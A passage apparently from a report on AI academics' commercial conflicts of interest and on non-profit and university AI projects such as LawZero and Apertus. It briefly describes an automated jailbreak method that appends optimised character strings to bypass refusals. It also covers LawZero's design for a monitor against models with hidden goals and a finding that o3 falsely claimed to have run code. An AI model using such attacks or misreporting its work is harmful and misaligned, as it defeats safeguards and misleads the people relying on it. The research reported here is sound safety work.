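The bill probably would not have covered World Labs at the time, because the company had raised $230 million in total and was unlikely to spend $100 million of it on one training run. Li had also campaigned for more public computing for universities long before she founded the company. Her argument about academic research had some merit, because most academics study models that companies have released, and companies worried about liability might release fewer. But her investor had a large stake in the outcome, and readers needed to know that to weigh her argument.

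Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and proposed that a group of researchers led by Li develop new safeguards (Fortune). The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025). Li led the work with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report lists Li's affiliation as Stanford and notes that organisations are named only for identification.

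The report recommended more transparency, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers, so it does not look like a favour to World Labs. Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which California passed in 2025, but the law does not include the shutdown requirement that Li and her investor had opposed. The report had three leaders and many contributors, so nobody can isolate Li's influence on it.

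In May, Stanford announced that Li would advise its president on AI, including research, partnerships and student careers (*Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute*, 2026). She also became co-chair of the advisory council of Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. She is on partial leave from Stanford, which suggests that she has either a part-time appointment or an approved exception to the rule on management jobs.

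In July 2026 Li and eight colleagues published a policy brief about the technology her company sells. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald et al., 2026) discloses her post at World Labs in a footnote, uses Marble as an example of a mature product, and adopts a classification of world models that Li first published on the company's blog.

Some of their recommendations could help World Labs. They opposed a "rigid regulatory playbook" at this stage and asked for publicly funded datasets of robot movements, which are expensive for a start-up to collect. They also wanted independent tests of world models, which could impose costs on the company. The footnote lets readers take her interest into account. The following month, in an interview about the brief titled *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), Stanford HAI introduced Li only as its founding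 director. She warned that a few "well-capitalized firms" could dominate the field, but the interview did not mention that her own company had raised more than $1 billion.

### Percy Liang and Together AI

Percy Liang directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and co-founded Together AI, which rents out computing power and sells access to open-weight models. The centre's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose. Together was not among the ten companies scored in the first edition, but it could benefit if the index increased demand for open models.

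The roles overlap more directly in HELM, a set of tests that the centre launched in 2022. The first version tested 30 language models on 42 kinds of task and measured properties such as accuracy, fairness and speed. The researchers ran many of the open models on computing power provided through Together. HELM later added Together's RedPajama models, so a centre led by one of Together's founders was ranking the company's products.

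There is no public evidence that Liang changed a score to help Together. HELM's researchers published their code, questions and the models' answers, so a competitor can check the results. It is harder to check the centre's choice of tasks and models. A benchmark can leave out tasks that a developer's models do well on, and the raw answers do not show why the researchers left them out.

Liang was also a senior adviser on the California report, alongside Dawn Song of Berkeley. Song co-founded Virtue AI, which sells security testing for AI systems and could gain customers because the report supports outside evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues list both advisers by university, as they do Li.

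### Zico Kolter, Gray Swan and OpenAI

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan with his colleague Matt Fredrikson and their doctoral student Andy Zou. The company tests AI models for security weaknesses and sells tools to protect them. It grew out of research the three published in 2023 on an automated way to bypass a chatbot's refusals. Their software added a string of characters to a harmful request, then repeatedly changed the characters, keeping the changes that made the model more likely to comply. Strings that worked on open-weight models often worked on ChatGPT and other closed systems.

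Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and soon became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, he kept his seat on the board of its controlling non-profit and gained the right to observe meetings of the for-profit company's board.

OpenAI has also used Gray Swan's testing, and its documentation for o3-mini, a model released in January 2025, includes results from Gray Swan's public contest, in which people try to make models produce harmful answers. Kolter therefore had a stake in a company that tested OpenAI's models while he led the committee that oversees their safety. Gray Swan earns more if developers buy more tests, but it could lose a customer if its findings delay a release.

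OpenAI disclosed this connection when it announced Kolter's appointment, naming him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. The public does not know whether he takes part in decisions about hiring the company or judging its results. His research makes him unusually well qualified for the committee, because he has found ways around the safeguards it has to assess.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

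Dan Hendrycks, who is not a professor, leads the non-profit Center for AI Safety and was lead author on the MMLU test. The non-profit's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047 while he owned shares in Gray Swan. Versions of the bill required developers to hire outside auditors, and in July 2024 the news site Pirate Wires and other critics argued that this could bring Gray Swan business.

Hendrycks responded by giving up his AI company shares and challenging the bill's opponents in venture capital to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a sympathetic account, values the shares he gave up at about $20 million. That figure is uncertain because shares in a young private company have no market price.

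Giving up the shares removed Hendrycks's financial interest but did not end all the objections. He was also a safety adviser to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and Musk publicly supported the bill. One of the largest donors to the Center for AI Safety was Open Philanthropy, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Hendrycks does not personally profit from these connections, but critics can still question his independence.

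### Industry funding among AI academics

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined how many AI professors had received money from large technology companies. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could identify had received such money. The share was slightly higher among those who had written about AI ethics.

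The four universities are among the most prominent in the field, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Many professors do not list their funding, and those who do may differ from the rest. The study also counts a small grant from ten years ago the same as current support for a whole laboratory. It compares technology companies' strategy with the tobacco industry's, but does not measure whether funded professors reach more favourable conclusions. It also does not cover shares in professors' own companies, which are the main interest in the cases of Li, Liang and Kolter.

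In a larger study of language research, *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Mohamed Abdalla, Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues analysed 78,187 papers and 701 authors' CVs. Industry's presence among authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022, and a few companies accounted for most of it. The study measured who took part in the research, not whether industry money changed the findings.

A 2017 Cochrane review combined 75 studies of industry sponsorship and found that drug and device trials paid for by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favourable results. The difference may partly reflect which products companies choose to test. AI research has no comparable evidence, partly because benchmarks vary more than clinical trials do.

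### Activities outside the rules

Stanford professors normally have to report a stake in a company privately to the university if it relates to their work. The requirement to tell the public is much narrower:

| Activity by a professor who owns part of an AI company | Counts towards Stanford's 13 days | Public disclosure under Stanford or NSF rules |
|---|---|---|
| NSF-funded study that could affect the company | No | Only if the university requires it |
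| Paper written as a paid consultant | Yes | Yes, of the paid role |
| Benchmark built without federal funding | No | Not specifically required |
| Opinion article written as a professor | No | Not specifically required |
| Advice to a US government body for little or no pay | No | Not specifically required |

Stanford treats unpaid or modestly paid government advice as public service rather than consulting. NSF also exempts income from advisory committees run by public bodies. These exemptions make sense for a professor who has no company, because governments need advice and the work brings little income, but they are less suitable when the advice could affect a stake worth millions.

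Other institutions have rules that cover some of the missing disclosures. Leading AI conferences ask authors to declare funding and competing interests, but a ranking published only on a website may never go through a conference. Newspapers set their own rules for opinion articles. California's financial disclosure law generally exempts members of purely advisory bodies, so disclosing members' interests may be voluntary for a panel like the one Li helped lead.

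### Disclosure, recusal, divestment and independent management

Disclosure takes little effort and lets the expert stay involved. A sentence about World Labs under Li's article would have let readers judge her argument for themselves. But people may not adjust enough for a conflict once they know about it. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when the participants knew about the payment, and the participants did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Guessing the value of coins is much simpler than judging AI policy, but the experiment is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

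Recusal, or leaving a decision to others, suits Kolter's position because OpenAI's other directors could decide when to hire Gray Swan and how to use its results. It works less well when someone's interest covers the whole subject. Li could hardly have helped lead a report on frontier AI while staying out of every question that might affect an AI start-up or its investors.

Divestment, which Hendrycks chose, removes the financial interest most completely. But private shares can be hard to sell, and a founder who gives them up may still have a job, friends and a reputation tied to the company. Divestment without resignation would achieve little for a serving chief executive such as Li. It is more reasonable to expect divestment from someone with a small stake and a major public role.

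Under independent management, someone without a stake controls the part of the work that the conflict could bias. Stanford already requires this in the rare cases where it lets professors accept research money from their own companies. For a benchmark, Liang could give technical advice while an outside committee chose the tasks and decided when to add or remove a Together model. The weakness is that the university appoints the manager and has interests of its own. Stanford HAI runs a large programme for corporate affiliates, and the university benefits when its professors' companies succeed.

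A complete ban on such ties would deprive governments of advice from people who have trained or attacked frontier models, since much of the knowledge about these models is inside companies. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has said he hopes academics and technologists will be the ones to inform policymakers (Fortune). His firm invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in who gives that advice, but his point is reasonable. NSF also encourages researchers to work with industry.

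Governments can use the founders' knowledge without giving them control of the conclusions. A panel could take evidence from Li, Liang and Kolter, publish their interests, and leave the drafting to people without shares in AI companies. That would be slower, and the drafters might misunderstand technical details, but the founders could correct factual errors in a public review that showed which changes they had requested.

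## Montreal: Element AI and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, whose University of Montreal group introduced the attention mechanism, helped start two organisations that drew on the city's academic AI researchers. Element AI, founded in 2016, sold AI services to businesses until a larger software company bought it. LawZero, a non-profit launched in June 2025, is trying to design an AI system with no goals of its own.

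### Element AI

Bengio founded Element AI with the entrepreneur Jean-François Gagné and several partners. They wanted to bring professors' research to banks, insurers and other businesses that could not recruit AI specialists. Large American technology companies were setting up laboratories in Montreal at the time, and Element AI offered local researchers a Canadian alternative.

Professors could join Element AI as "faculty fellows", keeping their university posts and giving the company part of their time, much as Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto. The universities kept their teachers, but the fellows had a possible conflict of commitment, and any who held shares also had a conflict of interest. Element AI probably fell outside the narrow official definition of a spin-out because it began with the expertise of many researchers rather than one university's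 patent.

Investors including Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia put US$102 million into Element AI in June 2017, when the company was eight months old. A second group, including Quebec's public pension manager, the provincial government and the consultancy McKinsey, added US$151 million in 2019. Including its earliest funding, the company raised about US$257 million in total and grew to roughly 500 employees.

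Element AI struggled to turn this expertise into products. Much of its early work was custom projects, which are hard to resell. A model that predicts one insurer's claims depends on that insurer's data, so the next customer needs new work by expensive specialists. The company also paid for a research laboratory and offices in several countries before it had much revenue. Meanwhile, cloud companies were adding ready-made AI tools to services Element AI's customers already used.

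In November 2020 ServiceNow, a California company that makes software companies use to manage their internal work, agreed to buy Element AI. The Globe and Mail reported a price of about US$230 million, less than investors had put in. Venture investors usually recover their money before founders receive anything, and the newspaper said the founders' shares had lost most of their value.

ServiceNow mainly wanted the researchers and their technology, and it planned to wind down most of the customer business. Bengio became an adviser. The research group continued under its new owner and worked with Hugging Face on StarCoder, an open-weight coding model released in 2023.

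### LawZero's structure and funding

LawZero (2025) said it had chosen to be a non-profit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". Yoshua Bengio founded both LawZero and Mila, a non-profit AI institute in Montreal that incubated LawZero and became its operating partner. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff on the second floor of Mila's headquarters in July 2026. Bengio's website lists him as a full professor at the University of Montreal, Mila's scientific adviser, and LawZero's co-president and scientific director.

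Because LawZero is a non-profit, Bengio has no shares in it that would rise in value if it launched a product early. But it still needs money. OpenAI also began as a non-profit, in 2015, and created a for-profit arm in 2019, largely to pay for computing. LawZero is already considering products, including a safety tool for other companies' models. Its other co-president, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that the team would celebrate if competitors became so safe that nobody bought its product.

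LawZero started with US$30 million, as Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported. Early donors included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's Schmidt Sciences, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. The Gates Foundation donated later. Some donors have links to frontier developers. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Open Philanthropy's main funder also invested in the company.

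In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had promised it up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million), far more than the donors gave at the launch. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open a Berlin office and secure computing in Canada through the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). If the governments pay the full amount, LawZero will have raised roughly as much as Element AI did.

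This money reduces LawZero's need for sales but makes it more dependent on governments, whose pressure it also wanted to avoid. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented the grant as a way to strengthen the country's AI capacity and build AI "on Canadian terms". Bengio wants the technology to be a global public good. The two aims could conflict if, for example, a funder objected to sharing the work with a rival country.

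LawZero's board makes decisions of that kind. Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs it, and its members include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report on frontier AI. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that Bengio wants the board to help decide whom to work with and how to prevent the technology from becoming "a tool of domination". The board can refuse a partner or a grant, but it would have to replace any lost funding.

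### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, would predict what is true without trying to influence what happens. Its developers believe that current models can acquire unwanted goals in two ways: by imitating people, who have goals, and by learning to produce answers that users approve of. Bengio, then at Mila, and his co-authors proposed the alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a more detailed design:

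1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. "This drug works" becomes "the manufacturer said on 3 May that this drug works". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs count as observed facts.
2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the rewritten data. It treats "the drug works" as one possible explanation of why the manufacturer said so.
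3. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor judges how likely each one is and combines the results.
4. Ordinary computer code decides whether to release an answer or allow an action, using the Predictor's estimate of the possible harm.

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating an initial estimate with the evidence. Suppose 20% of similar drugs work. The manufacturer would praise a working drug 90% of the time and a useless one 60% of the time. After the manufacturer's claim, the probability that the drug works is:

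(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

If an independent laboratory then reports that the drug works, the probability that it does rises to 77%, assuming the laboratory would report this for 90% of working drugs and 10% of useless ones. A model that imitates text might repeat the manufacturer's confident claim.

Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers never reward the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects its answers had in the world. They can record those effects as data for a later model, but the current model gains nothing from manipulating people.

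The same Predictor could check the actions of an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent deletes a database, for instance, the Predictor would estimate the probability of a specified harm if the agent acts (p₁) and if it does not (p₀). The code would block the action if:

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α

Here α is a threshold that the developers choose. If the action raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 2%, the difference is about 3.0, and a threshold of 2 would block it. If the action raises the probability from 2% to 2.1%, the difference is only about 0.05, so the action can go ahead.

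Choosing a threshold is harder than these examples suggest because the rule measures relative odds. An action that raises the probability of harm from 50% to 80% produces a difference of 1.4, so a threshold of 2 would also allow it. Developers would therefore need lower thresholds, or additional rules, for situations that are already dangerous.

### Objections to the design

Bengio and colleagues argue that training would not reward the Predictor for changing the world to make its predictions come true, which even a system designed only to predict accurately might learn to do. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so changing future events cannot improve its score.

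Training might nevertheless produce a Predictor with hidden goals by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, an upper limit on that probability:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training scores, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

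The formula is useful only if both numbers are small, and nobody has measured them for a real system. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. If a harmful plan had to pass 20 checks and the Predictor had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving each one, the plan would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. But one misconception could cause the same mistake in all 20 checks. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained networks repeat errors in this way.

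A related objection, known as eliciting latent knowledge, is that a model may have learned something its answers do not reveal. The Predictor might learn what people would say about a drug instead of whether it works. Bengio's team would require the Explainer to consider whether every claim it explains is true, and would penalise inconsistent explanations during training. They expect this to favour true explanations because one fact can explain many separate reports. That is plausible for a repeated physical measurement but less certain when many sources share a prejudice. The team accepts that the design does not fully solve the problem and that its assumptions about language need testing.

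The proof also does not cover misuse, honest errors caused by missing data, or attempts to deceive the Predictor with malicious text, all of which a working guardrail would face. Deception matters because the agent under inspection may write the description of its own action. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent checks and controls on the whole system, which would limit the damage from a mistaken prediction.

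Critics also doubt that companies will choose a predictor when customers want agents, or that LawZero can finish in time. According to the introduction to a podcast interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio replies that new research extends the predictor into a capable agent with the same safety guarantees, and that the design need not cost more than current models. The published proof does not cover such agents, and the cost cannot be confirmed until someone trains a system with this design.

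### What LawZero has built and what it can afford

By late 2026 LawZero had published its mathematical safety case and non-technical accounts of the design, but it had not announced a finished Scientist AI that outsiders could test. The safety case sets requirements for the software that separates facts from claims but does not provide a complete algorithm for it. LawZero released the safety case with proposals for experiments, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The most immediate product would be a guardrail for existing models, and LawZero has discussed working with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere.

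LawZero's funding is large for a university project but small compared with a frontier developer's. Investors valued OpenAI at US$852 billion in March 2026. Zhipu's research spending in 2025 alone was about twice the Canadian and German commitment. In October 2026, Canada also promised the commercial developer Cohere an equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion, more than five times what the two governments together offered LawZero (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026).

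The money could still pay for a substantial model. At US$4 per chip-hour, the price assumed for Stable Diffusion, US$200 million would buy 50 million chip-hours. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in total, ten times the estimate for Zhipu's GLM-5. LawZero also has to pay for staff and many failed experiments, so it could not spend everything on one training run. It can probably afford to test whether the idea works in a large model, but not to keep matching companies that release new models every few months.

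### Whether safety researchers should leave frontier companies

Bengio wants more researchers as well as more money. On 8 October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* in the online publication Transformer, addressing it to researchers he had trained or who had learned from his work. He argued that companies' safety teams were not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that the teams' work sometimes conflicted with the aim of releasing the next model. He asked safety-minded staff to consider joining LawZero or similar organisations, which "answer to no shareholders".

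Bengio is recruiting, so he has an interest in this appeal, although he owns no shares that would gain from it. He also acknowledged the main reason to stay, which is that employees have far more information and resources than the public. They can study a model before its release and change how the company trains it. If the most cautious people leave, their successors may raise fewer objections.

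Staff can also pressure companies collectively. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. Their positions gave the statement authority, but it did not commit the signatories' employers to slow down.

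When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, important colleagues who stayed at the company publicly endorsed his concerns (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A public departure can thus help the people who remain to speak up, but doing so may also carry a risk. In October, three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed disputed the decision and warned of a "chilling" effect on employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

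Some people who leave frontier AI companies still examine those companies' models. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent evaluator, and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. An outside evaluator can publish findings that a company might prefer to keep private, but it often needs that company's permission to test an unreleased model.

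Transluce is a non-profit launched in 2024 by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT. It develops open tools for studying AI models, including Docent, which helps people search long records of an agent's behaviour. In 2025 it tested OpenAI's o3 before release and found that the model sometimes produced false claims that it had run code on a computer it did not have. Transluce could publish this finding because it was independent, but it relied on OpenAI for access to the model before release.

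A researcher who can delay an unsafe release may therefore achieve more inside a company, while one whose managers ignore warnings may achieve more at an evaluator or at LawZero. But Ramadori expects LawZero to grow to about 100 people by mid-2027, so it could hire only a small fraction of the employees who signed the July statement.

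## Universities that train open models without founding a company

In 2025, researchers at two Swiss universities trained Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a public supercomputer. They released it free of charge, without founding a company to sell it. Apertus is fully open, so outsiders can download its weights and rebuild its training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, Stanford University, and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi have also released fully open models.

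### Training Apertus

EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND gives the training compute of the larger one:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The team's own, more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴. Either figure is close to the estimate for Zhipu's GLM-5 (6.8 × 10²⁴), so a university project can match the scale of the main training run of a leading open-weight developer.

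The run used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips in Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. It took about six million chip-hours, 40 times as many as training the first Stable Diffusion. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed for Stable Diffusion, it would have cost $24 million. The team estimates that repeating the run would take about 90 days and use five gigawatt-hours of electricity.

That figure leaves out failed runs and experiments. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS committed more than ten million chip-hours, worth over $40 million at the same price, to Apertus and related specialised models. The ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, also funded the work.

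The technical report credits 102 people: three leaders, a core team of 17, 70 other contributors and 12 advisers, two of them from the law firm Vischer. Many worked on only one part, so the full-time equivalent was probably much smaller. The project also trains specialists. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), points out that few students anywhere get to work on a modern AI model.

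Much of the team's work was fixing problems with the supercomputer. Slow file storage and a fault in Nvidia's driver software made the training speed vary unpredictably, and a bug in the operating system crashed some machines. Late in the run, the team tried storing numbers with less precision. This sped up training by 26%, but after about 300 billion tokens the model's error rose sharply, and the team went back to the earlier version. Companies seldom publish what they learn from such problems.

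### Copyright opt-outs and personal data

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list which pages automated crawlers may collect. Developers who respect these files usually apply the rules in force on the day of collection. The Apertus team applied the rules of January 2025 to pages collected as far back as 2013:

1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed, and selected the top million in English and the top million in other languages.
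2. It downloaded each site's current robots.txt file, if the site was still online.
3. If the file blocked AI crawlers, it removed all of that site's text from every year of the data.

This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. The team treated a missing file as permission. A writer whose work appears on someone else's website also has no say, because only the site's owner controls the file.

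To remove personal data, the software searched for email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced them with markers. This step would miss names, home addresses and medical details because they have no regular format to search for. The team also removed the 5% of documents in each of nine languages that its classifiers rated most toxic.

The team used Goldfish loss to keep the model from memorising text. This method skips about one token in 50 when calculating the model's error, so the model never learns to predict that token in that passage. It chooses the tokens by a rule based on the preceding words, so it skips the same ones whenever a passage recurs. A 500-token passage contains about ten skipped tokens. If the model predicts each one correctly half the time, it will reproduce the whole passage about once in 1,000 attempts.

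The team tested this by inserting passages from old books into the training data, each between one and 128 times. The method suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages repeated 128 times. It does not prevent the model from paraphrasing a book.

### How well Apertus performs

The Apertus team trained its model on text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the data was not in English. But it trained the model to follow instructions in only 149 languages and tested it in 94, so the 1,811 figure does not show how many languages the model can write well.

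Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the finished model with others on tests of knowledge and common sense:

| Test (% correct) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU (57 subjects, in English) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Global-MMLU (many languages) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense, many languages) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

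Apertus did best on multilingual common sense but trailed the two open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, by a wide margin on knowledge. It was weaker still in mathematics and programming. Before instruction training, it trailed them even on the team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland, scoring 60.2% against 68.6% for the similar Llama 3.1 and 72.7% for Qwen.

A lack of computing power explains little of Apertus's weaker results, since Ai2's OLMo 2 32B scored higher on MMLU with about a fifth as much training compute. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter version on the Swiss questions. The team suspects that it set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, too low for the larger model, but it had no time to test other values at full scale. Apertus had also not yet gone through the reinforcement learning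 that improved many competitors at mathematics and code.

The data rules may also have reduced the model's quality somewhat. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme that adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that developers of truly open models have to do without some data. The rules removed only 8% of English tokens, but the sites that block AI crawlers may include some of the best-edited text on the web.

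### Apertus 1.5

The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). It accepts images and audio, can reason before it answers, and handles texts four times as long as before. *Apertus v1.5 70B*, a page by the hosting company Featherless, reports two trillion tokens of additional training, which adds about 8 × 10²³ operations. The team released the weights first and promised, in Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, to release the technical report and intermediate versions of the model in the following weeks.

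*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus has had more than four million downloads and at least 70 known deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, which keeps sensitive text away from commercial services. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, found version 1.5 more useful than the first version but still not faithful enough to its sources, and has not used it for clients.

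An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds on Apertus, told Ibrahim that when it launched, the first version was about two years behind the best American models. The MMLU result points to a similar gap, since OpenAI had reported 70% for GPT-3.5 two and a half years earlier, though with different prompts. Artificialy's head of deep learning said version 1.5 still trailed other open-weight models on multi-step tasks.

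Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Users who have a choice will still compare Apertus with those models, and a developer with few users learns less about its model's mistakes. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton agreed to share feedback volunteered by users of its AI assistant with the Apertus team, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

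### Ai2 and OLMo

Professors from the University of Washington have led much of the work at Ai2, a non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. Ai2 has created companies, including Xnor.ai, which Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, but it has not formed one around its OLMo language models.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. It published the training data, code, logs and intermediate versions along with the weights. The Interconnects article *Olmo 3*, by one of the model's developers, says it is important that such models compete on performance and do not merely copy models that are 6 to 12 months old. Olmo 3.1 followed within a month. Data Phoenix reports that Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 chips, which raised the score on an instruction-following test by more than 20 points.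 The extra training used about 113,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $450,000 at $4 per chip-hour.

Ai2 then lost many of the people who had built OLMo. Ali Farhadi, its chief executive, announced his departure in March 2026, and Peter Clark, a founding member, took over temporarily. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the largest scale and that this was "really hard to do" inside a non-profit. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had led OLMo, and the core of the OLMo team. The Decoder reported that Hajishirzi, Farhadi and Ranjay Krishna kept their professorships.

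A change in funding contributed to the departures. Ai2's main funder is now a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions. GeekWire's sources said Ai2 now has to propose individual projects for funding instead of receiving an annual budget. That arrangement is a poor fit for large training runs, because a team needs to hire people and reserve chips before it knows which experiments will work.

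Ai2 still has substantial support from NSF and Nvidia, which awarded it $152 million over five years for open scientific models. In May, Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced that the first computers were running. If Ai2 spent the whole award on computing at $4 per chip-hour, it would get 7.6 million chip-hours a year, enough for one training run the size of Apertus's and little else. In October, Ai2 released software for training large mixture-of-experts models, so it has not given up on bigger models, but Clark emphasised longer-term research and scientific applications.

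Microsoft got the OLMo team's experience without having to buy a company, whereas Google had to buy one when it hired Hinton and his students. A non-profit structure protects the models from sale, but staff can still leave.

### Marin and K2

Percy Liang's group at Stanford runs Marin, a project that publishes its experiments while they are in progress. Before testing an idea, a researcher describes it on a public web page and states what the test should establish. Others can criticise the plan, read the code and watch the results arrive. Failed experiments stay visible, whereas a conference paper might omit them. When the error of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model kept jumping during training, outsiders could follow along as the team tried to fix the problem and eventually changed the design.

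Google supplied most of Marin's computing through a programme that lends its chips to researchers, so Marin depends on a frontier developer even though it has no investors. In the Apertus team's tests, Marin's 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.5% on MMLU, ahead of the smaller Apertus model (60.9%) but behind Llama 3.1 8B (72.4%).

The Abu Dhabi government founded MBZUAI in 2019 and funds it, including an institute for large models with laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley. The university can hire full-time engineers, while most others rely on doctoral students. Its first K2 model, from 2024, had 65 billion parameters, and the chat version scored 65.7% on MMLU in the Apertus comparison. K2-V2, released in December 2025, has 70 billion. MBZUAI published the weights, data, code and intermediate versions of both. Its K2 models have no connection with Moonshot's Kimi K2.

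The formula 6ND puts the four projects on a common scale. Token counts for Olmo, Marin and K2 are approximate:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Main source of computing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Swiss public supercomputer |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Philanthropy |
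| Marin 32B | Late 2025 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Google |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | Abu Dhabi government |

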